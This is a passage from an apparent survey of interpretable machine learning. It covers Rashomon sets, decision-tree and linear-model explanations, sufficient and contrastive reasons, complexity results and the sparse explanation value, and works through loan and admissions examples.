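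For simplicity, suppose the sample contains equally many applicants of each kind. A learner using H takes a majority vote within each kind. With seven applicants per kind, the majority in the sample is the less common outcome 12.6% of the time, which raises the risk for that kind from 30% to 70%. The estimation error is therefore 12.6% of 40 percentage points, or about 5 points. A learner using H_I pools 32 kinds in each vote and seldom picks the wrong outcome.

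| Training cases | Risk with H | Risk with H_I |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (one of each kind) | 30 + 12 = 42% | 35 + 1 = 36% |
| 448 (seven of each kind) | 30 + 5 = 35% | 35 + 0 = 35% |
| 960 (fifteen of each kind) | 30 + 2 = 32% | 35 + 0 = 35% |

The restriction raises accuracy by 6 points with 64 training cases, makes no difference with 448, and lowers accuracy by 3 points with 960. With unlimited data, the loss would be 5 points.

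With 64 cases, the restriction helps only because repayment is hard to predict. If all applicants of the same kind had the same outcome, one case of each kind would be enough to learn the perfect rule in H, while the best rule in H_I would still be wrong about an eighth of applicants. Dziugaite and colleagues note more generally that the usual bounds on estimation error shrink in proportion to 1/√m as the number of examples m grows, but can shrink in proportion to 1/m if the risk is close to zero. A rich class that fits the problem almost perfectly may therefore do better than a simple one even on a small sample.

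### What a count of trees can guarantee

The guarantee for whole-number scoring cards extends to any finite class, such as the trees of a given depth. For one tree chosen in advance, the probability that the gap exceeds t is at most 2e^(−2mt²), by a result called Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that this happens to any of M trees is at most M times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

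t = √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

There are at most 3.3 × 10¹¹ trees of depth 3 on 20 yes-or-no features, so ln M is about 26.5. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, t is about 12 percentage points. So, with 95% confidence, a depth-3 tree that mislabels 10% of the training examples has a risk of at most about 22%. At depth 5, t rises to about 24 points.

Such bounds are very loose because they must hold for the worst tree in the class and the worst possible population, and because M counts many trees that compute the same function. For the sleep apnoea card, the bound was nearly ten times the observed gaps. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 2 points for depth-3 trees would take about 38,000 examples. The bound doubles between depth 3 and depth 5, but this does not show that deeper trees do worse on any particular dataset.

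### Are there simple models among the good ones?

The loan example fixed the difference in approximation error at 5 points. In a real problem nobody knows this difference, but there is an argument that it is often small. Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains all models in a class whose performance is within a chosen margin of the best. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) introduced the Rashomon ratio, the share of the class that belongs to this set, in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. They argue that if the ratio is large, the set probably contains a simple model.

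Suppose a class has 100,000 models, of which 1% are in the Rashomon set. If 500 models are chosen at random, the probability that none of them is in the set is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. A learner restricted to those 500 models could therefore almost certainly still find a good one.

Semenova and her co-authors acknowledge, however, that simple models are not a random selection. For the parity of five features, for example, trees of depth 4 can be useless no matter how many deeper trees are perfect. Their second theorem therefore uses two more realistic conditions: every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, and models that are close to each other have similar losses. The set then contains at least as many simple models as the number of well-separated models that fit into it. But these conditions alone guarantee an accurate simple model, whether the Rashomon set is large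 or small, because the best model must have a simple neighbour with nearly the same loss. The size of the set only affects how many accurate simple models there are.

Semenova and colleagues also tested the idea on 38 tabular classification datasets. They trained logistic regression, greedy trees, random forests, boosted trees (many small trees added together) and support vector machines. They could not measure the Rashomon ratio for all these models together, so they estimated it by sampling 250,000 trees of depth 7 for each split of the data, with a margin of 5 points. On the datasets with the largest ratios, the five methods had training accuracies within about 5 points of one another, and each method's test accuracy was within about 5 points of its training accuracy.

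Even the largest of these ratios were about 10⁻³⁹. At that ratio, a random selection of 3.3 × 10¹¹ trees, as many as there are depth-3 trees on 20 features, would almost certainly contain no good tree. If simple models do well on these datasets, simple classes must fit real data much better than random selections do. The experiment supports a useful rule of thumb, running several standard methods first and searching for an interpretable model if they perform about equally well, but it does not confirm the explanation based on random selection.

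Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, propose a reason why simple models often do well on data about people. Whether someone reoffends or falls ill depends partly on chance, so the labels are noisy. If a share ρ of labels flips at random, a classifier with risk R then has risk ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R. With ρ = 20%, risks of 10% and 15% become 26% and 29%, so the difference shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3. Noise also makes the training error vary more from sample to sample, which increases overfitting. Analysts who check their models on held-out data will notice this and choose a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models will perform well.

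In experiments on four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees as label noise increased. On 19 datasets, simpler hypothesis classes had larger Rashomon ratios. These results are a good reason to try simple models on medical or criminal justice records, but a much weaker reason to try them on tasks such as reading printed digits, where the label hardly depends on chance.

### An arbitrary choice

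If many models are about equally good, the choice among them is partly arbitrary, even though it can determine what happens to an individual. Two classifiers that each mislabel 20% of loan applicants may disagree on as many as 40% of them. If one approves an applicant and the other does not, the bank cannot justify the refusal by saying its model is more accurate. Semenova and colleagues found that label noise tends to increase such disagreements, so they may be most common on the datasets where simple models do best.

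*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Rashomon set, the set of near-equal models, may contain more than 10¹² trees with only ten features and a depth limit of 4. Its program, SORTD, lists these trees in order, starting with the best, and users can then apply criteria that the training objective left out. In one experiment, the researchers compared how often each of the ten million best trees correctly made a positive prediction for members of two groups. A bank could use such a list to look for a fairer tree among those that are about equally accurate.

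The list also shows that one tree may reveal little about which features matter. Arslan and colleagues ranked features by how much the results worsened without them, using the best tree alone, the best 100 and the best 10,000. On a scale where 1 means the same order, the single best tree's ranking scored at least 0.7 against the ranking from 10,000 trees on only 5 of 29 datasets. The ranking from 100 trees did so on 17. The five most important features were more stable, and were largely the same for one tree as for 10,000 on 19 datasets.

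In *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018) tested stability by training each method 50 times on overlapping parts of ten datasets and comparing which features the resulting models used. Linear models were the most stable and decision trees among the least stable. But two of the three linear methods have no mechanism for setting weights to zero, so they use nearly every feature each time, and one of the two tree learners had no depth limit. The results are therefore a poor guide to how stable a five-feature card or a depth-3 tree would be.

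### Comparisons on real data

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. Nine methods predict numbers and were tested on 137 of the datasets. The other seven predict yes-or-no labels and were tested on the remaining 79. The researchers tuned each method separately for each dataset, with at most 50 trials per setting, and limited ordinary decision trees to depth 6.

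The methods ranked in a clear order at predicting numbers. Explainable boosting machines, which add up a learned curve for each feature and sometimes a surface for a pair of features, did best. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind. Ordinary linear models did worst, and decision trees were not much better. Simple properties of the data, such as how nonlinear it is, predicted fairly well which method would do best. On these tasks, people who insist on a linear model or a small tree often lose accuracy that another interpretable model could provide.

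For yes-or-no labels, boosting machines had a slight advantage, and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, was clearly worse than the rest. The other five methods, which included logistic regression, greedy trees and GOSDT, overlapped too much in performance to rank. The properties of the data gave almost no help in predicting which method would do best, so the study recommends trying several.

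GOSDT's optimal trees were much smaller than the greedy ones and only slightly less accurate, but took about 100 times as long to train. The study calls this extra time an "interpretability tax". The slowest method for both kinds of task was a neural network that learns a separate curve for each feature. The study limited final training to five minutes per model, so the extra time matters little to a hospital that trains one model a year, but more to a company that retrains its models every hour.

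The study did not include any black-box models, so it cannot measure what is lost by using only interpretable ones. It cites a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but that work focused on models that add up one curve per feature. Semenova, Rudin and Parr tested random forests and boosted trees alongside simpler methods on 38 datasets. Where the Rashomon ratio was large, the training accuracy of the forests and boosted trees was at most about 5 points higher. A gap that small justifies looking for a simple model, but a hospital might well refuse to give up 5 points of accuracy.

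These results provide little evidence about images or text. Semenova, Rudin and Parr warn that even the depth-7 trees they used to estimate the ratio may be unsuitable for images. A depth-3 tree checks at most three pixels of a photograph or three words of a document. That may be enough to recognise some spam, but not to tell whether a photograph contains a dog. When each raw input carries so little information, a small tree has a large approximation error, and any reduction in estimation error is unlikely to make up for it.

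### Finding a readable rule

A class may contain a perfect classifier that the learner cannot find in a reasonable time. Dziugaite and colleagues call the resulting loss the optimisation error, which is the gap between the training error the learner achieves and the lowest one possible in the class. They illustrate it with an example from the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in which the readable class consists of formulas with three terms, such as

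(A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F).

Results from 1988 and 1994 show that, even when some formula of this kind labels every case correctly, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a three-term formula with low error unless RP = NP. Few computer scientists believe that RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. Unlike most of Koch and colleagues' lower bounds for trees, these results do not assume the exponential time hypothesis.

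The problem becomes easy if the learner may return a longer formula. An OR of ANDs can always be rewritten as an AND of ORs. For example, "(A and B) or (C and D)" is equivalent to

(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D).

With three terms, each OR takes one entry from each term, so it has at most three entries. Twenty features and their negations give 40 possible entries and 10,700 possible ORs. The learner starts with all 10,700 joined by AND. For every training case labelled yes, it deletes the ORs that are false for that case. It never deletes an OR that belongs to the correct formula, because a yes case makes all of those true. The remaining formula is therefore false for every no case, and the deletions make it true for every yes case in the sample.

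This takes a computer very little time, but the result may have thousands of ORs, too many for anyone to read. It may also need far more data. For a classifier that makes no training errors, the standard guarantee of a risk below ε with confidence 1 − δ requires (ln M + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, where M is the number of formulas in the class. There are at most 3⁶⁰ three-term formulas on 20 features, because each term can include a feature, include its negation or leave it out. Guaranteeing a risk below 5% with 95% confidence then takes about 1,400 examples, compared with about 148,000 for the larger class, which has 2¹⁰⁷⁰⁰ formulas. Requiring the readable form thus reduces the data needed but can make the computation intractable.

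### Simplicity and equity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying a rule can reduce both accuracy and equity, although people often accept some loss of accuracy because they expect a simple rule to be fairer, or at least easier to check for unfairness. In their model, a college ranks its applicants and admits a fixed share of them. An applicant's quality depends only on certain features and not on membership in an advantaged or disadvantaged group, but the advantaged group is more overrepresented at higher levels of quality. A simple rule puts applicants who share certain features into one cell and scores them all by the cell's average quality. Efficiency is the average quality of those admitted, and equity is the disadvantaged group's share of the places.

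Suppose the two groups are equally large, and applicants succeed only if they have both good grades and a strong essay. In the advantaged group, 90% have good grades and 80% have strong essays. In the disadvantaged group, the figures are 10% and 20%. Grades and essays are independent within each group. A college that looks only at grades and admits 10% of applicants chooses at random among those with good grades. Of those admitted, 74% succeed and 10% come from the disadvantaged group.

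The college can improve both figures by first admitting the disadvantaged applicants with good grades and strong essays, who make up 1% of all applicants. If it fills the other places at random from the remaining applicants with good grades, 76% of those admitted succeed and 17% are disadvantaged. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some improvement of this kind exists for every simple rule in their model. The result covers shallow trees and rules that drop features. A more general version covers any rule that ignores group membership and gives the same score to applicants of different quality, which includes many scoring cards.

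Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second theorem concerns the incentive to use group membership in decisions. If the college sees both grades and essays, group membership adds no information about quality. If it sees only grades, group membership becomes informative, because 80% of advantaged applicants with good grades also have strong essays, compared with 20% of disadvantaged ones. A college that cares only about success would then admit every advantaged applicant with good grades before any disadvantaged one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with laws that forbid employers to ask about criminal records. In a field experiment by Agan and Starr, racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect, perhaps because employers used race to guess who had a criminal record.

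The most accurate rule can be less fair than a simpler one, and the first theorem does not imply otherwise. If the college admitted the 37% of applicants with both good grades and strong essays, only 3% of its places would go to the disadvantaged group. Choosing the same number by grades alone would give that group 10%. The rule that improves on grades alone does so by putting disadvantaged applicants ahead of advantaged ones with the same grades and essays, so it has to use group membership. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that using group membership is common when the groups reflect, for example, where people live or went to school. Where the law forbids it, the college cannot use the improved rule.

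Their model also assumes that the college knows the average quality of every cell exactly, so it has no estimation error. With real data, dividing applicants into more cells leaves fewer cases in each. A sample of 200 past applicants would contain about two disadvantaged applicants with good grades and strong essays, which is too few to estimate how well such applicants do.

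## The size of a model and the size of the reason for one decision

Limits on a tree's depth or a linear classifier's number of nonzero weights control the size of the whole model, but someone refused a loan wants the reason for one decision. That reason can be much shorter than the model, and shorter than the path the case takes through a tree.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has

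(a steady job and a clean record) or (a guarantor and collateral).

A sufficient reason for a decision, which many papers call an abductive explanation, is a set of features whose values for an applicant fix the decision, whatever values the other features take. Someone with a steady job and a clean record gets the loan with or without a guarantor, so these two features are a sufficient reason. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose change can alter the decision. If the same applicant has no guarantor, losing the job turns the approval into a refusal, so the job alone is a contrastive reason. Both definitions usually require that the set contain no unnecessary features.

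Sufficient reasons can be much larger than contrastive ones. When a model computes the parity of ten features, changing any single feature flips the answer, so each feature is a contrastive reason by itself. But the only sufficient reason consists of all ten features, because changing any feature left out of it would flip the answer.

In the loan example, every decision has a sufficient reason of two features. An approved applicant has both features of one pair. A refused applicant lacks at least one feature from each pair. Lacking a clean record and collateral, for example, rules out approval whatever else is true. But every tree for this rule has depth 4. If an applicant has the first feature the tree tests in each pair but lacks the second feature in whichever pair it finishes testing first, the decision still depends on the fourth feature after three tests.

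Every sufficient reason for a decision shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason for it. Otherwise, changing the features in the contrastive reason could flip the decision while the whole sufficient reason stayed fixed. For an applicant with all four features, the sufficient reasons are the two pairs, and the contrastive reasons are the four ways of taking one feature from each pair. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) presents a program that can list all the reasons of both types for trees and forests, and can take users' preferences into account.

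### Redundant tests on a path

One tree for the loan rule tests the job first and, if the applicant has one, the record. If the applicant fails either test, the tree tests for a guarantor and, if there is one, for collateral. An applicant with a job, a poor record, a guarantor and collateral goes through all four tests, but the tests on the job and the record are redundant because the guarantor and the collateral are enough to determine the decision. The tree still needs those two tests for other applicants. Five of its seven paths contain at least one redundant test.

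Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) that this redundancy can be arbitrarily large. Their example is the rule "yes if at least one of these m features holds". While every test has come out negative, the answer depends on the untested features, so a correct tree must keep testing. If only the last feature tested holds, the path contains m tests, but that one feature is a sufficient reason for the answer. Every correct tree for this rule has such a path, so a better learning algorithm cannot avoid the redundancy.

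They also found redundant tests in all 24 example trees they took from textbooks, surveys and other publications. These tests affected 11% to 80% of the paths in each tree. In four optimal trees from GOSDT and its forerunner OSDT, 55% to 75% of the paths had redundant tests. One of these trees classifies final positions in noughts and crosses, and has a path that tests five squares for a cross, although crosses in the top right and bottom right corners are enough for its decision. GOSDT's penalty on leaves does not prevent redundant tests, because a test that is useless for one case may be necessary for another.

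Izza and colleagues then trained trees on a large collection of public datasets. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in trees from IAI, a commercial program that aims at interpretability, with a depth limit of 6. In trees from ITI, an older program with no such limit, 46.9% were redundant. The redundant paths covered 20.1% of all possible inputs for IAI and 37.7% for ITI. Some of ITI's trees were very deep. One for thyroid disease had a path with 40 tests, while the sufficient reasons it contained had only five or six features. ITI sometimes tests the same feature more than once on a path, so this comparison somewhat overstates the number of irrelevant features.

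A simple program can remove the redundancy. It takes each feature on the path in turn, lets it vary, and checks whether the case could now reach a leaf with a different label. If so, the program fixes the feature again. Otherwise, it drops the feature for good. For the applicant with a poor record, the program can drop the job and then the record, because a guarantor and collateral are still enough for approval. It keeps the guarantor and the collateral because letting either vary opens a path to refusal. The running time grows at most in proportion to the number of features times the size of the tree. IAI needed 70 seconds on average to train a tree, and removing the redundancy took another 0.06 seconds.

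Izza and colleagues conclude that people should not call decision trees interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. They establish that a path is not a reliable statement of the reason for a decision, which can mislead people in serious cases. One tree for predicting reoffending checks for juvenile crimes before predicting that a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes will reoffend. A lawyer who reads the path might think that the juvenile record affected the prediction, but the tree would have made the same prediction if the person had committed juvenile crimes.

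Shallow trees still have short reasons, because a path with four tests always contains a sufficient reason of at most four features. The redundancy can grow without limit only if the depth does too. Someone working out a prediction by hand also needs the redundant tests, since they have to follow the path. Izza and colleagues think the informal belief that trees are interpretable has some justification, because a computer can quickly find a reason with no unnecessary features. On that view, a tree gives good explanations only when combined with a program that shortens its paths.

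### Reasons in a linear rule

The length of a reason can vary even more in a linear classifier. Suppose it has ten yes-or-no features, where the first has a weight of 6 and the other nine have a weight of 1 each. The classifier outputs yes if the weights of the features that are yes add up to at least 5.5.

| Case | Output | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| The first feature holds | Yes | The first feature |
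| The first does not hold, but six or more others do | Yes | Six of the others that hold |
| The first does not hold, and at most five others do | No | The absence of the first and of four others |

The reasons therefore have one, six or five features, although the formula is the same each time. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) show in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that one can find the smallest reason by taking features in order of their contribution to the decision, largest first. In the third case, the total could reach 15 if all ten features were free. Fixing the first feature as absent lowers this maximum to 9, and also fixing four others as absent lowers it to 5, below the threshold.

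The order in which a program drops features can affect the size of the reason it returns. If the first feature and six others hold, the first feature alone is a sufficient reason, and so are the other six together, with none of the six unnecessary. A program that drops features one at a time, as in Izza and colleagues' method for trees, might drop the first feature early and return the other six.

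Measures of a model's size cannot capture this variation. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) compare different kinds of model by their decision complexity, the minimum number of parameters needed to classify a new case. They offer it as a partial measure of how hard a model is to simulate by hand. For a tree they count all the nodes, including the leaves, and for a linear model they count the features plus any constant term. The loan tree therefore scores 13 and the linear rule 11, which makes the linear rule slightly simpler by this measure. Yet every decision the loan tree makes has a reason with two features, while some of the linear rule's decisions need a reason with at least six. Their count for trees also fits their definition poorly, because classifying a single case uses only the nodes on one path.

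### Classifiers whose every decision has a short reason

*Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) defines interpretability by the length of reasons. A family of classifiers is interpretable if, for some fixed k, every decision of every classifier in the family has a sufficient reason of at most k features. This also guarantees contrastive reasons of at most k features, because one can flip a decision by taking any case with the opposite decision and copying the values in its sufficient reason. The converse fails for parity, where changing any one feature flips the decision but a sufficient reason must include every feature.

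Trees of depth k satisfy the definition. Linear classifiers in general do not, because a reason for a majority rule's decision on n features must include more than half of them, so no fixed k is enough for every n. Sparse linear classifiers with at most k nonzero weights do satisfy it, because the values of those k features determine the weighted sum and therefore the decision. Cooper and colleagues overlook this family when they write that shallow trees are the only commonly used one that qualifies.

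A k-DNF formula is an OR of ANDs in which each AND has at most k entries. Cooper and colleagues prove that every decision of a classifier has a sufficient reason of at most k features exactly when k-DNF formulas exist for both of its labels. The bank's approval rule is a 2-DNF formula, and so is the matching rule for refusals:

(no job and no guarantor) or (no job and no collateral) or (poor record and no guarantor) or (poor record and no collateral).

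If a formula for approval is an OR of ANDs, any AND that is true of an applicant guarantees approval, so it contains a sufficient reason. Conversely, joining the reasons for all the approvals with OR gives a formula for approval. A formula with short ANDs for one label does not guarantee short reasons for the other. Under the rule "yes if all ten of these features hold", one missing feature is a sufficient reason for a no, but a reason for a yes must include all ten features.

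Short reasons also limit how many reasons a classifier needs. For each label, kᵏ are enough, however many features the data have. The proof uses the fact that every reason for approval must contradict every reason for refusal on at least one feature, since otherwise one applicant could satisfy both. Any reason for refusal has at most k entries, so at least one of its entries contradicts at least 1/k of the reasons for approval, and those reasons all contain the opposite entry. The same argument then applies to those reasons, using a reason for refusal that is compatible with the entry they share. After k rounds, at least 1/kᵏ of the reasons for approval contain the same k entries. Only one reason can contain them, because no reason has more than k entries, so there are at most kᵏ reasons for approval. The loan rule reaches this limit, with 2² = 4 reasons for refusal.

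If every decision has a short reason, the whole classifier has a description whose length does not depend on the number of features, but that description may still be unreadable. With k = 5, the limit is 3,125 reasons for each label, so a person might easily follow each decision and never grasp the whole rule.

The definition also admits classifiers that need deep trees. In a majority rule on 2k − 1 features, any k features that agree are a sufficient reason, although the tree needs depth 2k − 1. Cooper and colleagues looked for a family of this sort that a program could learn from data, and propose nested k-DNFs. These start from a grid of conditions with k rows and k columns. Each AND takes conditions from the left end of one or more rows, without gaps and with at most k in total. For the loan rule, the grid is:

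| | |
|---|---|
| steady job | clean record |
| guarantor | collateral |

This arrangement keeps the reasons for refusal short too. Any AND that includes a condition also includes every condition to its left in the same row. So if two conditions in the same row fail, the one further left rules out every AND that the other would, and the reason for a refusal needs at most one failed condition from each row.

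Nested k-DNFs include every function of k features and every OR of at most k ANDs with k conditions each. For k = 3, an OR of three ANDs on nine different features needs a decision tree of depth 9. But nested k-DNFs do not include the majority rules when k is 3 or more, and they can use at most k² different conditions.

Cooper and colleagues' program found the two-part formula when given every possible input to the loan rule with its correct label, while the greedy tree learner CART needed depth 4. They then compared the two methods on 11 datasets and called the results comparable, which is fair for small k. With k = 3, CART's trees averaged 82.3% accuracy on test data and the nested formulas 81.6%, or 81.5% when the program learned a formula for the opposite label. With k = 6, the trees averaged 87.1% and the formulas 82.8%, or 84.0% for the opposite label. The formulas usually had fewer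 than half as many ANDs as the trees had leaves, but a formula lists the reasons for only one label, so a reader has to work out the reasons for the other. Part of the gap in accuracy may be due to the program, which chooses ANDs greedily and gives different results from run to run.

### How hard it is to compute a reason

Barceló and colleagues study how the computation needed to answer a question about a model grows with the model's size. They call one class of models more interpretable than another if the question is easier to answer for models in that class. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* extends the comparison to questions about all inputs at once. The two papers give the following results, where "fast" means in polynomial time.

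| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest sufficient reason for this decision? | NP-complete | Fast |
| What is the smallest set of features that is sufficient for every input? | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest change that flips this decision? | Fast | Fast |
| How many inputs with these values get a yes? | Fast | #P-complete |

No fast method exists for the NP-complete or coNP-complete problems unless P = NP, and computer scientists think #P-complete problems, which involve counting, are even harder.

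The smallest reason for one decision is easier to find in a linear classifier than in a decision tree, because each feature contributes separately, regardless of the others. In a tree, the effect of fixing one feature depends on which others are fixed, so a program may have to try a great many combinations. A decision can also have a huge number of equally small reasons. If all 21 features of a majority rule hold, any 11 of them are a sufficient reason, so there are 352,716 such reasons.

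The global question has only one minimal answer, the set of features that can ever change the decision. For a tree, a program can find this set by comparing pairs of leaves. For a linear classifier, checking for nonzero weights is not enough, because a feature with a nonzero weight may never change a decision. Suppose three features add 2 points each, a fourth adds 1, and the threshold is 4. The first three always add up to an even number, so the fourth can raise a total from 2 to 3 or from 4 to 5, but never from below 4 to 4 or more. Checking whether a feature has no effect can require solving the subset-sum problem, which is to determine whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

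Trees and linear classifiers thus rank in opposite orders for local and global sufficient reasons, so which class is more interpretable in this sense depends on which kind of reason one wants.

### Whether easy computation means easy understanding

Barceló and colleagues present their results as a test of whether a formal measure, computational difficulty, agrees with common beliefs about which models are interpretable. They do not claim that it is the right measure of interpretability, since most definitions of interpretability refer to people. The measure agrees with common beliefs about neural networks, since most of these questions are harder to answer for neural networks than for either trees or linear classifiers.

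The measure is less informative about the small models that people usually call interpretable, because it describes how the work grows as models get larger. A tree of depth 3 tests at most seven features, so a computer can find the smallest reason by trying all 128 sets. Scoring cards also avoid the worst results for linear classifiers, because their weights are small whole numbers. Barceló and colleagues show that counting is fast with such weights, and the subset-sum problem can also be solved quickly when its numbers are small.

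A reason that a computer finds instantly may also give a person little insight. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) describes a tree that learns the boundary y = x as many if-then rules, and argues that these rules are as uninformative to a human as the weights of a neural network. For a case far from the boundary, the tree might give the reason that x is above 70 and y is below 30. That reason is correct and short, but someone could read dozens like it without noticing that the tree is comparing x with y.

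Conversely, a question may be easy for people even though it belongs to a class that is hard for computers. For example, finding the smallest reason for a tree's decision is NP-complete in general, but anyone can read the reasons for an approval off the bank's formula.

There is better evidence that the reasons themselves are useful. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites experiments in which explanations of this type helped people predict a model's output more than scores that add up the features' contributions did. This is evidence that people can use a short sufficient reason once they have it, but not that the models whose reasons are easiest to compute are the easiest to understand.

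### Which reason to give

An applicant with a job, a clean record, a guarantor and collateral has two sufficient reasons for approval, and the bank must decide which to report. *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a language for asking questions about classifiers, constructs trees in which a decision has exactly two sufficient reasons, one smaller than the other. Reporting only the smaller reason is an obvious policy, but it hides the second, independent justification.

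*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) discusses the alternative of reporting, for each feature, the share of minimal sufficient reasons that contain it, and describes this as an unbiased measure of influence. This measure can give strange results. In the linear rule with weights of 6 and nine 1s, suppose that all ten features hold. There are 85 minimal reasons: the first feature alone, and the 84 ways to choose six of the other nine. The first feature appears in only one of them and scores about 1%, while each of the others appears in 56 and scores 66%. Most people would say that the first feature had the most influence, because it is the only one that is sufficient by itself.

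A refused applicant may be more interested in how to get a loan next time, and a contrastive reason answers that only partly. Consider someone with a job, a poor record, no guarantor and no collateral. The record alone is a contrastive reason, but clearing it will lead to approval only if the applicant still has the job. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) proposes explanations that also state what must stay the same. The method starts from a contrastive reason and a changed case that gets the other decision, here the same applicant with a clean record. It then finds a sufficient reason for the new decision, which is the job and the clean record together. The resulting explanation is that clearing the record and keeping the job guarantees approval, with or without a guarantor or collateral.

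Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on boosted trees and neural networks and found it fast enough for practical use. Its explanations generally required no more changes than those from popular programs that return only a single altered case. The guarantee covers the classifier's decision, not whether the applicant can make the change. Clearing a record, for example, may be impossible.

Critics also object that a strict sufficient reason must hold for every conceivable input, which can make it too large to be useful. A weaker definition requires only that the decision stay the same with probability at least δ when the other features vary at random. If the four features in the loan example are independent and equally likely to be present or absent, fixing the guarantor alone gives a 62.5% chance of approval. For an approved applicant, the guarantor is therefore a reason at δ = 0.6.

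But adding a true fact to such a reason can make it fail. If one also fixes the applicant's poor record, for example, the chance of approval falls to 50%. Programs therefore can no longer rely on dropping features one at a time, and Bassan and colleagues report that finding a reason with no unnecessary features becomes NP-hard even for decision trees. For the global version, which averages the probability over all inputs, they prove that fixing more features never lowers the average and that a program can find a minimal set for a tree in polynomial time. But the average is of limited use to a rejected applicant, because features that usually determine the bank's decisions may not determine the decision for that applicant.

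## Local interpretability that depends on the data

Some of a classifier's decisions have longer reasons than others, so the same classifier can be easier to explain in one population than in another, depending on which cases occur.

### One classifier in several populations

The tree for the loan rule has depth 4 whatever the population, but the average number of tests per applicant depends on who applies. The tree tests the job, the record, the guarantor and the collateral, and skips tests it does not need. If all combinations of the four features are equally likely, every applicant takes the job test, half take the record test, three quarters the guarantor test and three eighths the collateral test. The average is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.375, or about 2.63 tests. If 90% of applicants have a job and a clean record, and the rest are spread evenly over the other combinations, the average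 is 2.08. If instead 90% have a job, a poor record and a guarantor, it is 3.84.

Every decision under the loan rule has a sufficient reason of two features, so its average reason size is 2 in any population. For other classifiers, the average can depend on the population. In the linear rule with one weight of 6 and nine weights of 1, a decision about someone with the first feature has a sufficient reason of one feature, while a decision about anyone else needs five or six. Suppose the other nine features are independent and each holds for half the population. The smallest reason then has 1.2 features on average if 95% of people have the first feature, and 5.0 if only 5% do.

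A limit on depth or on the number of weights gives only an upper bound on these averages, here four tests for the tree and ten features for the linear rule. It cannot measure them, because the written form of each classifier is the same in every population.

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, study the average size of the smallest sufficient reason when all inputs are equally likely. They use a theorem by Smyth, which implies that a fairly shallow tree approximates any classifier for which this average is small. Short local reasons therefore guarantee a kind of global surrogate, though the tree's number of leaves may be exponential in its depth. The guarantee assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which is far from true of a bank's applicants.

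### Distance from a reference case

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, propose the sparse explanation value (SEV), a less demanding measure than the size of a sufficient reason. It compares a case with a single reference case that gets the opposite decision, usually one with typical values for that group, such as the mean or median of each feature. There are two versions:

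- SEV⁻ is the smallest number of features in the case that must take the reference's values to flip the case's decision.
- SEV⁺ is the smallest number of features in the reference that must take the case's values to flip the reference's decision.

In one example, a model rates an applicant as high risk who rents, has only a high school education and wants more than $10,000. The reference is a low-risk applicant with a mortgage and a bachelor's degree who wants $5,000 to $10,000. Across the eight possible combinations of these features, the model rates an applicant as high risk if the loan is over $10,000, or if the applicant both rents and has no degree. Giving the reference applicant the larger loan is enough to change the rating to high risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. Reducing the first applicant's loan doesn't change the rating unless their housing or education changes too, so SEV⁻ is 2.

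SEV⁺ is never larger than the size of the smallest sufficient reason, because copying all of that reason's values into the reference must flip its decision. It can be smaller, for example if an applicant has none of the four features in the bank's loan rule and the reference has only a job and a clean record. Removing the reference's job leads to a refusal, so SEV⁺ is 1. But having no job is not a sufficient reason for refusal, since someone without a job could still get the loan with a guarantor and collateral.

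Sun and colleagues found that ordinary models often have low SEVs. They trained two logistic models, boosted trees and a small neural network on German credit data with 20 features. The models' average SEV⁺ was between 1.0 and 1.1, and their average SEV⁻ was between 1.3 and 1.7. On income data, a logistic model with an L1 penalty had an average SEV⁺ of 1.95, with 88% of its weights at zero. A model with an L2 penalty had almost no zero weights, but its average was only slightly higher, at 2.30. Boosted trees trained on home credit data from the scoring company FICO did worse, with an average SEV⁻ of about 4.

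SEV can also be a training objective. To lower SEV⁻, the program takes each training case with the decision of interest, swaps one feature at a time for its reference value, and finds the lowest resulting probability of that decision. It penalises the model if this probability is still above the threshold. A second penalty keeps the reference on the other side of the threshold, because otherwise copying its values might never flip a decision. On the income data, this brought the SEV of every case down to 1 with little loss of accuracy for linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, even though the linear models had no zero weights. Training a neural network took two to three times as long as it did without the penalties.

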